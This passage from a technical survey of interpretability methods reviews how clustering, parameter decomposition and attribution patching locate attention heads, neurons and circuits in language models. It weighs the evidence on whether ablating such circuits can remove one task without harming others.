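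Trained heads are far from randomly oriented, so nearly half of all head pairs are coupled significantly more strongly than chance. To get a usable graph, Wang kept only the links that stood out from others of the same kind and the same distance between layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links, counting a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs. The Louvain algorithm, a predecessor of Leiden, divided this graph into five communities, and the result was stable across ten random seeds. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

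One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's induction heads, which copy repeated text, and two of the three name movers from the IOI circuit. The community boundaries therefore don't follow the IOI task, because they separate heads that do the same job in it. This grouping might reflect a real division in the model or just the limits of the method, since weights show which heads could exchange information but not whether they do so on a given prompt.

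Wang tested this community on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the second half only by looking back at the first, so the difference in loss between the halves measures its ability to copy. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages destroyed 94.7% of this ability, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8%, so the clustering had found other heads that help with copying but that a search for induction heads had missed. The ablation result replicated in six models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters.

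This is good evidence that the community contains the heads that do the copying, but a weaker case for deleting the whole community. Its thirty heads are about a fifth of the model's attention heads, and two of them are name movers, so the group is useful for more than repeated random tokens. Wang also picked this community for ablation because its function was already known, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other four communities have identifiable functions.

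### Clustering neurons by their activity

Another approach is to group neurons that are highly active on the same prompts. In studies that do this for predefined functions, the groups tend to overlap heavily. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid both the predefined functions and the overlap by grouping neurons and prompts at the same time.

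The method starts from recordings of the MLP neurons in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a varied set of instructions. The recordings form a table with one row per neuron and one column per prompt. Each entry is the neuron's average activity on that prompt relative to its own usual level. An algorithm divides the rows and columns into a fixed number of modules, each containing some neurons and some prompts. It tries to maximise the product of the average activity inside the modules and a score for how evenly sized they are. Without the score, it could produce one huge module and several tiny ones. The algorithm reassigns neurons one at a time with the prompts fixed, then reassigns prompts with the neurons fixed, and repeats until no assignment changes.

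Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with five standard clustering methods. When splitting the 3-billion-parameter model into five modules, their algorithm scored 56.9 on the objective and the best alternative scored 34.6. This shows that the search works well, but the algorithm was designed to maximise this objective, so a high score can't show that the model itself has separate modules.

The method also requires each neuron to belong to exactly one module, even if the neuron works as part of several. With 20 modules, the average module contains 5% of all the MLP neurons recorded, so deleting one would remove a substantial part of the model.

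Activity is also a poor guide to function, as the inhibition heads in Colored Objects showed. When Shilov and colleagues replaced their score with scores based only on activity, the resulting communities explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than communities with shuffled members. Their clustering method differs from Yu and colleagues', so this result doesn't directly test the Qwen modules, but it is a strong reason to check any group found from activity by ablating it.

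### Clusters that fail when ablated

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) applied this kind of check to attention heads. Heads can be active together because they perform a function jointly, because they share an input but contribute little, or because they add similar signals that later layers cancel out. A clustering algorithm cannot distinguish these cases, but ablation should do serious damage only in the first.

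To form the clusters, Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight on each of 2,000 prompts and marked the head as focused on a prompt if this weight was above the head's median. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each pair of heads tends to be focused together, after accounting for all the other heads, and a clustering algorithm grouped the strongly connected heads. The "closure test" zeroes the outputs of a cluster's heads and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

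Xu tested two ordinary ("dense") models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Each MLP block in OLMoE-1B-7B consists of 64 alternatives, and the model picks a few of them for each token. The table shows the change in loss, where a positive number means worse predictions, and the change in the correct token's logit.

| Model and text | Heads in cluster | Loss, cluster ablated | Loss, random heads ablated | Correct token's logit, cluster ablated |
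|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |

Xu counts the four dense clusters as passes, one of them weak, and the OLMoE cluster as a failure. The best result is the OLMo cluster on natural text, where ablation cut accuracy from 28% to 10% and random ablations slightly improved the loss. The weak pass is Pythia's cluster of 25 heads across seven layers. Ablating it did less than twice the damage of ablating random heads from the same layers. The OLMo result on synthetic text is hard to interpret because the model got only 1% of the answers right when continuing a repeated pattern before any ablation, so there was little ability to remove.

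On natural text, clustering the OLMoE heads in the usual way recovered essentially nothing that matched known types of head. Xu suspected that different heads work together depending on which experts are active, so he split the prompts into four groups by expert choice and clustered the heads separately in each. In one group of 637 prompts, the clusters matched the known types far better than clusters from random splits did. But ablating the most isolated cluster improved predictions on those prompts, and improved them even more, by 1.25, on all the other prompts.

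For someone who wants to remove a behaviour, loss and accuracy are safer measures than the logit of the correct token, which Xu recommends as the main indicator. By Xu's measure the OLMoE cluster also looks important, because the logit fell by 1.52. But a model's predictions depend only on differences between logits, so an ablation that lowers all of them equally changes no prediction. In Pythia's natural-text test, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the logits of competing tokens must have fallen by almost as much overall. Xu attributes this gap to later layers that make up for the missing heads. A general shift in the logits seems at least as good an explanation, although the cluster does have some real effect, since accuracy fell from 28% to 21%.

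Xu's method also relies partly on predefined categories. He chose the number of clusters by comparing the clusters with labels for known types of head, such as previous token heads, and used the same labels to help pick which cluster to ablate. Clusters found on synthetic text and on natural text in the same model also agreed little better than chance, so a cluster found on one kind of text may not be a unit that the model uses on other kinds.

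The same ablation test shows that a head's attention pattern is only a rough guide to what the model would lose without it. Xu applied the test to Pythia early in training, after 512 steps. The previous-token heads already had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them did no damage. In OLMo, heads that would later attend to the first token mattered for accuracy before they developed that pattern.

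### Splitting the weights instead

All these methods group whole neurons or heads. If several heads share a function, or one head takes part in several functions, no grouping of whole heads can isolate a single function. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. It treats all the trained weights as one long list of numbers and tries to write this list as a sum of simpler lists, each of which carries out one piece of the computation.

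Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for these parts:

- They add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible are needed on any one input.
- Those that an input doesn't need can be ablated, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The third requirement is strict because it covers every combination of the supposedly unneeded parts. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Ablating both changes nothing, so they would pass a test that only switches off all the supposedly unneeded parts at once, but ablating either one alone would change the output. A more extreme case is a decomposition with a separate part for every training example, each built to give the right output on its own example. It would reproduce the model perfectly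 when only the right part is on, but explain nothing about how the model works. The third requirement rules this out because the parts for other examples would interfere when switched on.

This is the most useful property these methods aim for when the goal is to remove a behaviour. If a decomposition met the requirement perfectly, deleting a part would have no effect on any input that doesn't need it. The way the parts were found would make the deletion specific, and an engineer would only have to check which inputs need the part.

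Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (2025) was the first method in this line. It stored each part as a full-sized set of weights, so every part took as much memory as the model itself. The next method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, used smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix and is the product of two vectors, so it reads one direction in the matrix's input and writes one direction to its output. Researchers used these methods mostly on toy models, where they could check the results against mechanisms they already knew, and on one layer of GPT-2 small.

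The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works on a full language model. A second neural network estimates the importance of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a strength between its importance and 1, so an essential subcomponent stays fully on while an unneeded one can take any strength from 0 to 1. The model's output has to stay close to the original, and a penalty pushes the importances down. The earlier stochastic version chose the strengths at random, and VPD also uses an adversary that searches for the combination that changes the output most.

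### Parameter decomposition in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP weight matrices. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token. Making more subcomponents available didn't increase the number used, which suggests that the method isn't splitting real mechanisms into ever narrower pieces.

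The decomposition is far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss rises to 2.84 when the unneeded subcomponents are set to random strengths, and to 2.99 when each subcomponent is scaled by its estimated importance. The original model had reached 2.99 after about 9% of its training compute. The third requirement is also only partly met. After 20 steps of search, the adversary could shift the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, which is more than Shilov and colleagues' threshold for calling a community necessary. After 320 steps the divergence was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't needed, because nobody deleting a part would choose the worst possible combination. This is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee against collateral damage approximate, and each deletion still needs its own test.

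The results do support looking beyond whole heads. Most subcomponents of the query and key matrices spread across several heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make several heads attend to recent tokens, one of them more strongly than the rest. Ablating this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query subcomponents barely changed it. Deleting only the strongest of these heads would leave part of this behaviour in place and would also remove whatever else that head does.

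Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents active, the probability rises to 0.895. These six form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female, and the other detects that a pronoun is likely after "lost". But the six leave out most of what stops the model from predicting other words. When an adversary chose the strengths of all the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of attack.

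Cutting the path was easier than explaining the whole prediction. Ablating one subcomponent of the last attention layer in the original model changed its top prediction from "her" to "his". But another subcomponent on the same path, which helps fetch information from the previous token, is important on almost every token in ordinary text. Even when the parts are this small, a circuit for one prediction can include both specific and general ones, so an engineer would have to choose which to ablate.

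In the one practical trial, Bushnaq and colleagues changed a behaviour without removing it. They found six subcomponents that respond almost only to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face. They rewrote the output direction of one of them so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", a surprised face. The edit worked but also changed some other predictions. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, small add-ons commonly used to adjust a model with little compute, on the same weight matrix. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed text in general more than the manual edit did, but disturbed the text around the emoticons less. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. The researchers say they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to them, so most behaviours would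 probably be harder to edit this way.

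## How attribution links modules to tasks

Clustering and decomposition produce modules but don't show which tasks depend on them. An experimenter can find out by ablating each module on each task's prompts, which is manageable for five communities of heads but slow for thousands of communities or hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution methods use a few runs of the model to estimate all these effects at once, giving each unit a score. Researchers also use the scores to decide which units belong in a task's circuit, so errors in the scores affect what an engineer would delete.

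### Patching one unit at a time

Activation patching, the resample ablation described earlier, measures a unit's effect exactly. During a run on the clean prompt, it replaces the unit's activation a with a′, the unit's activation on the corrupted prompt. The effect is the metric L in this patched run minus L in the normal clean run. If L is the log-probability of the right answer, a negative effect means the unit helps with the task.

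Patching needs a separate forward pass for each unit on each prompt. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task, so patching all 1,188 components of Qwen3-4B, their largest model, would take about 1.2 million passes for one task, and patching its 350,208 MLP neurons would take about 350 million. Testing edges takes a comparable amount of compute. ACDC, the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries removing each edge in turn, and CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges when each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

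### Estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the extra forward passes with a first-order estimate. Treat L as a function of one unit's activation, with the rest of the clean run as the starting point. Close to a, this function is nearly a straight line whose slope is the gradient ∂L/∂a:

L(a′) ≈ L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Subtracting L(a) from both sides gives the score:

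effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Since a is usually a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives ∂L/∂a for every unit in one backward pass, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score the whole model on a pair of prompts. Shilov and colleagues used the same estimate, apart from its sign, to find neuron communities, with zero as the replacement value.

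Edge attribution relies on a unit's input being a sum. Swapping the term from unit u changes the input of a later unit v by exactly the difference in u's activation, so the edge's score is that difference multiplied by the gradient with respect to v's input. Papers differ on the sign. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, so a helpful edge gets a positive score.

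### Averaging the gradient along a path

The estimate fails when the gradient at the clean prompt doesn't reflect how the metric changes between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose the metric is min(z, 1), where z is a unit's activation, with z = 2 on the clean prompt and z = 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted activation lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the metric is flat above z = 1, so the gradient at the clean point is 0, and EAP gives this essential unit a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

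Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. At z = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct.

In a real model, the combined method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at every unit. Li and Subramani use five blends, starting at the corrupted prompt and stopping one step short of the clean one, which gives −1.2 in the example. Seth and colleagues' formula starts one step later and ends at the clean prompt, which gives −0.8 once the sign is matched. More points would bring both closer to −1. However, a straight path between the embeddings can become curved in later layers, so even an average over many points remains an estimate for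 units inside the model.

Another variant, EAP-GP, builds its path step by step based on how the model's output changes, to avoid flat regions. According to Seth and colleagues, it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) takes a different approach to the same problem. It keeps the model's outputs the same but changes the rules for computing gradients, so it needs only one backward pass. Li and Subramani list four changes:

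- The factor that rescales a component's input to a standard size counts as a constant.
- Each head's attention pattern also counts as a constant.
- An activation function σ (the nonlinear step inside an MLP block) gets the slope σ(z)/z instead of its true slope at z.
- Where an MLP block multiplies two signals together, each signal gets half of the usual gradient.

If min(z, 1) were an activation function, the third rule would give it a slope of 1/2 at z = 2. The estimate would be (0 − 2) × 1/2 = −1, which is correct without any averaging. But Li and Subramani compute the gradient on the corrupted prompt, where z = 0, and estimate the effect of restoring the clean activation. The rule uses the ordinary slope of 1 there, so the estimate is 2, while the true effect is 1.

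The second rule holds attention patterns constant, so RelP's score for a unit leaves out any effect the unit has on where later heads attend. This is a limitation for circuits like the one for IOI, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. RelP can score the S-inhibition heads only on their other effects. EAP-IG lets gradients pass through attention patterns, which may be one reason the two methods often choose different components for the same task.

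### Learned masks

All these scores consider one unit at a time, although a unit's importance depends on which others are working. Learned masks avoid this by choosing the whole circuit together. Each edge gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and passes on this mixture:

w × its real value + (1 − w) × its ablated value

The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the w on each edge to keep the output close to the full model's, while a sparsity penalty pushes each w towards 0. An edge keeps a high w only if it improves the match by more than it adds to the penalty, given the other edges that are on. After training, the researcher rounds each w to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit.

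This procedure favours finding edges that are enough to perform the task over finding all the edges that must be removed to disable it. If either of two edges is enough, the penalty will tend to switch one off, and the starting values may determine which. The resulting circuit is faithful, but ablating it leaves the other edge in place, so the model may still perform the task.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, applied this approach to the edges of language models in 2024, replacing the values on ablated edges with values from corrupted prompts. Each component then receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream, which takes a lot of memory. On IOI with many templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit in GPT-2 small with 2.65 times fewer edges than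 the next-best method's, for the same faithfulness. It also found circuits in CodeLlama-13B that matched the full model on true/false expressions with 0.04% of its edges.

Masks can go on nodes too. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) trains masks for blocks, heads and neurons together, with a separate penalty for each level. Switching off an MLP block also switches off its neurons. The paper reports using 5 to 10 times less memory than earlier methods, and finds that many neurons inside "important" components are irrelevant to the task. This is a reason not to delete a whole MLP block just because it appears in a circuit.

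### Combining scores and masks

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, use EAP to discard edges with very low scores, then run Edge Pruning on the rest. The EAP scores also set the starting values of the masks. They compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits that left out about 94% of the edges:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Circuit's logit difference |
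|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 | 3.13 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 | 3.48 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 | 3.42 |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning, and its logit difference was only slightly lower. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads, while EAP alone dropped some of them at this sparsity. These heads have low individual scores because they act through the name movers. A lenient threshold keeps them in the circuit through the first stage, so the second stage can evaluate them together with the heads they influence.

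The inhibition heads were among the few parts that distinguished IOI from Colored Objects in Merullo and colleagues' comparison, so a method that drops them could miss some of the best candidates for task-specific ablation. However, Gu and colleagues tested only one task in one small model and didn't tune the threshold for the first stage.

### Adding unit scores into a module score

A researcher can score a module by adding up the scores of its units. Li and Subramani do this on a smaller scale when they add a head's scores over token positions and over the entries of its activation vector. Addition suits EAP because the first-order estimate of the effect of patching several units together is the sum of their separate estimates. Repeating the sum for each task shows which tasks a module seems to serve. A good candidate for removal has a large score on the target task and small scores on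 other tasks, and some removal experiments rank single units by a ratio of target-task to other-task scores.

The sum can be badly wrong when units interact. The table shows two units that each have an activation of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The EAP-IG figures hold when many points along the path are used.

| Metric | True effect of patching one unit | True effect of patching both | Sum of EAP scores | Sum of EAP-IG scores |
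|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(z₁ + z₂, 1): either unit is enough | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| z₁ × z₂: both units are needed | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

EAP misses the effect of the redundant pair and counts the effect of the cooperating pair twice. EAP-IG gets both totals right because its path changes the two units together, as patching the pair does. But if the module contains only the first unit, EAP-IG gives that unit −0.5 in both cases, although patching it does nothing in the redundant pair and destroys the behaviour in the cooperating pair. The score alone can't show whether a backup exists outside the module, so some later experiments ablate sets of units directly.

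Attribution scores of opposite sign can also cancel when summed over a module. A module containing both name movers and negative name movers could have a total near zero even though every head in it strongly affects the answer. Summing absolute values would show that the heads matter, but the total would no longer estimate the effect of ablating the module.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a strong interaction between three edges in GPT-2 small. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Accuracy was measured as how often the model scored the right name above the wrong one. Removing any one edge from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, and the three separate losses add up to only 0.4 percentage points. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%,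 and removing all three reduced it to 31.2%. A researcher who ranked edges by their separate effects would therefore have discarded all three. It is unclear why the second cut does so much more harm, since the edges form a chain that one cut already breaks.

### Nearly disjoint circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues mainly ask whether a task has a single circuit. They call a circuit ε-faithful if its score on the task is at most ε below the full model's. Circuits are non-unique if two different ones are ε-faithful, and strongly non-unique if their edges also overlap very little. This definition is useful, but a weak task metric makes it easier to satisfy.

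To find such circuits, they trained masks with DiscoGP, a method that looks for circuits, called sheaves, that can work with every other edge set to zero. The training loss has four terms, which favor circuits that do the task, have few edges, leave the rest of the model unable to do the task, and avoid edges in a circuit found earlier. The last term is new and penalizes each reused edge, which steers repeated searches towards different solutions.

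Two of the resulting IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of about 32,500. Both choose the right name every time, but they share only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Across the nine tasks and task variants they report, the overlap ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%. Twenty searches for IOI circuits produced circuits averaging 929 edges, and 11 edges appeared in all of them.

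The circuits differ mainly in their connections. The node overlap for the IOI pair is 64.2%, and each circuit uses about 70% of the model's nodes. Deleting all the heads and MLP blocks in one circuit would therefore remove much of the other and most of the model.

Other methods gave varying circuits even without a penalty on overlap. Changing only the order in which ACDC tested the heads of each layer produced IOI circuits with an average of 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. With Edge Pruning, the overlap between runs depended on the training target. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.34 when the circuit had to match the full model's predictions for all tokens, and 0.064 when it only had to do the task. Much of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from requiring only task performance, since a circuit can favour one name over another in ways that would not help predict ordinary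 text.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that such circuits should exist, but their experiments are much better evidence. If the effects of edges are roughly additive, and there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, then two circuits must give nearly the same output. Under a further numerical condition, they can also have little overlap. The proof counts only 156 removable parts in a model like GPT-2 small, which allows at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Its bound on the number of distinguishable outputs at least doubles with every additional logit or prompt. For a full vocabulary, the bound exceeds the number of circuits even on one prompt, so the guarantee no longer holds.

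A circuit that works alone may also do the task differently from the full model. The three edges in the removal experiment choose the right name 86.7% of the time by themselves. In this circuit, head 10.7, a negative name mover, receives no information that could direct its attention, so it probably attends equally to every token and suppresses each name it finds. The repeated name would be suppressed twice, so the circuit would choose the other name. This method works for IOI in isolation, but that doesn't show that the full model relies on it. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are active during normal operation, unlike backups that start working only after damage, but running each circuit alone can't establish this.

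They also argue that the three-edge core is unnecessary, because they found sparse, working circuits without it when they split IOI into two kinds of prompt. This evidence is weak because the right answer is always the first name in one kind and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either by position alone. On the mixed task, removing the core from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing, and searches that excluded the core found no circuit more than 80% accurate.

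### Deleting only one of the circuits

Two nearly disjoint circuits can each do IOI alone, but the model fails at the task when either is removed. Accuracy fell to 46.2% without the first circuit and 45.8% without the second, both slightly worse than guessing between two names. Removing the first circuit still leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive, as it was when the researchers tested that circuit alone.

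The result is encouraging for removal, but partly because Chen and colleagues trained the masks to favor circuits whose absence stops the task. Removing a circuit chosen only for faithfulness, or one missing a few redundant edges, could leave the task intact, just as removing one core edge did. The accuracy figures also cover only IOI, and cutting more than a thousand edges could easily damage other abilities.

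When removing any one of several circuits would stop the target task, some removals may harm other tasks much less than others, so it makes sense to compare the circuits before deleting one. The overlap penalty could also help find a less harmful circuit directly if it discouraged edges that other tasks need, instead of edges in an earlier circuit for the same task.

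## Does removing one task's circuit spare the others?

A circuit that matters greatly to its own task can still be a bad target for deletion, because other tasks may need the same units. Researchers can test for this with cross-task ablation, which means ablating one task's circuit while the model does another task. Li and Subramani did this for every pair of six tasks in five models. Removing a circuit made of whole components harmed other tasks about as much as its own, while removing a circuit made of individual neurons was much more selective.

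### Circuits of components and circuits of neurons

The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. Besides IOI, the tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and answering three sets of multiple-choice questions. In CopyColors, the model chooses the colour of an object described in a short passage. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain science exam questions.

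Li and Subramani scored every unit on 1,000 prompts per task, once with EAP-IG and once with RelP. The top 10% of units on a prompt form that prompt's circuit, and the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits form the task's circuit. They then set the task circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Besides the specificity gap, which compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the average damage from other tasks' circuits, two numbers describe the results:

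Reuse = the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

Necessity = (accuracy without a matched random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

| Units and method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
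| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are therefore consistent from prompt to prompt but barely specific to a task. Neuron circuits are specific, but the fixed set of neurons that represents a task covers very little of what the model uses on any one prompt. The contrast seen with zero ablation also holds with mean ablation, where the gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

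Ablating even the neuron circuits substantially harms other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on Addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks, on average. Most engineers would find that much collateral damage unacceptable, even with a specificity gap of nearly 30 points.

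### Nearly all the MLP blocks

The damage that removing a component circuit does to other tasks looks less surprising given how much of the model these circuits contain. At this setting, every component circuit that EAP-IG found includes more than half of its model's MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the Addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks and about 29 attention heads. Those blocks hold 229,376 neurons, while the neuron circuit for Addition has about 900. Zeroing every MLP block would probably stop a language model from doing anything useful.

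The circuits are also too similar for ablating them to have very different effects. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits contain 19 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and few or no attention heads. The circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI are identical, so ablating either one does the same damage.

The composition of these circuits also makes their necessity scores hard to interpret. The random control is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it, but when a circuit contains more than half of the blocks, too few remain to match it. If ablating the control does less damage as a result, the circuit will look more important than it is.

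RelP's results are some evidence that the MLP blocks are responsible for the low specificity. Its gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, with gaps of 13.1 and 13.7, while the gaps in the other three models are between −1.0 and 1.1. RelP's circuits contain only about 4 to 13 MLP blocks in the Gemma models, but in the other models they usually contain most of the blocks, as EAP-IG's circuits do. The experiments give strong reason not to delete whole MLP blocks, but they don't show whether a circuit made only of attention heads could be specific.

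Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that appear in all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, which are 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sends 76% of its attention from the last token to the beginning-of-text token, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attends mainly to the task's content: the digits in an addition problem, the truth values in a logical expression, or the names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the first token and the body of the prompt, and favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. All three heads seem useful for almost any prompt, which fits the idea that the overlap is general machinery rather than a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani did not determine what the MLP blocks do.

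### Components that only one task uses

Comparing two tasks' circuits shows which components they share, so a simple way to remove one task is to ablate only the components unique to its circuit. Li and Subramani tested this by splitting each pair of circuits into a shared core and two task-only sets, then ablating each set separately. For this experiment, they kept only components that were in the circuit for each of the 1,000 prompts.

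For five of the six tasks, ablation failed to remove the task while sparing the others. On all five, ablating the shared core did the most damage, and ablating the task-only components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. For IOI, Boolean Logic and CopyColors, ablating the task-only components had hardly more effect than ablating random ones. Some of these components may have been included because of errors in the attribution scores, and others may contribute to the task without being essential to it.

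Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on Addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks. This is the best evidence in the study that ablating whole components can be selective, although the damage to other tasks was still substantial. The MLP blocks may again be the reason. In all five models, Addition's prompt circuits contain more of these blocks than any other task's, so the components found only in its circuit may include blocks that the other tasks can partly do without.

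We can learn little from Boolean Logic about whether removing one task's circuit spares the others, because most of the models do poorly on it. Gemma 2 2B gets only 51% of the test prompts right, and guessing would give 50%.

### Neurons that change from prompt to prompt

Low reuse matters for removal because deletion is permanent, so an engineer has to choose one set of neurons for all prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, a single prompt's circuit has about 24,000 neurons. The task circuits average 2,242, so they leave out most of the neurons that scored highly on any given prompt. For most tasks, removing the few that recur across prompts still causes a large drop in performance.

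Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) left accuracy on IOI unchanged. One likely reason is that the neuron graph excludes attention heads, and the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small consists entirely of them. But an experiment on features points to another reason.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders covered the residual stream, including what the heads write to it. Ablating the 256 features that recur across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. When they ablated the top 10% of features for each prompt separately, the right name became more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while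 the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

Otherwise, feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, compared with −0.2% for components. Feature circuits achieved this with about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits. Features were also reused somewhat more often than neurons (17.3% against 9.4%), mainly because of Addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. However, the researchers held fixed the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This part accounts for 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer, and could preserve information about the task after the features are removed.

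The corrupted prompts for CopyColors and the ARC science questions keep the same questions but reorder the answers, which changes the correct letter but not the correct answer. Attribution will therefore favour units that track which letter goes with the answer over units that store scientific knowledge. Removing a circuit found this way for ARC might stop the model from answering multiple-choice questions while leaving its knowledge of science intact.

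### Two methods, two sets of units

The units an engineer would delete also depend heavily on the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task overlap less (0.23) than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56). Part of that 0.56 arises because EAP-IG tends to include most of the MLP blocks in every circuit. But the two methods also select largely different neurons, with an average IoU of 0.16.

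EAP-IG and RelP already differ in how they score components. Their scores on the same prompt have an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The correlation is highest in the Llama models, at 0.39 to 0.61, but even there the component circuits overlap by only 0.15 to 0.45. EAP-IG also tends to choose components in earlier layers than RelP does.

The two methods find largely different neuron circuits, yet these circuits have similar necessity and similar specificity gaps. Apparently, two largely different sets of neurons can each be important to a task and fairly specific to it. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that one task can have several nearly disjoint circuits, so a set of neurons can pass these tests without being the only circuit for the task.

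### Domains in larger models

Li and Subramani's models all have 4 billion parameters or fewer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran cross-task ablations on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and got much cleaner separation. To test whether language models divide their work as the human brain does, they sorted 46 tasks into four domains that rely on different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

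Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different right answers, such as a sum with one number changed. Han and colleagues scored the MLP neurons much as EAP does. They kept the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model. The average IoU was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. When they grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains.

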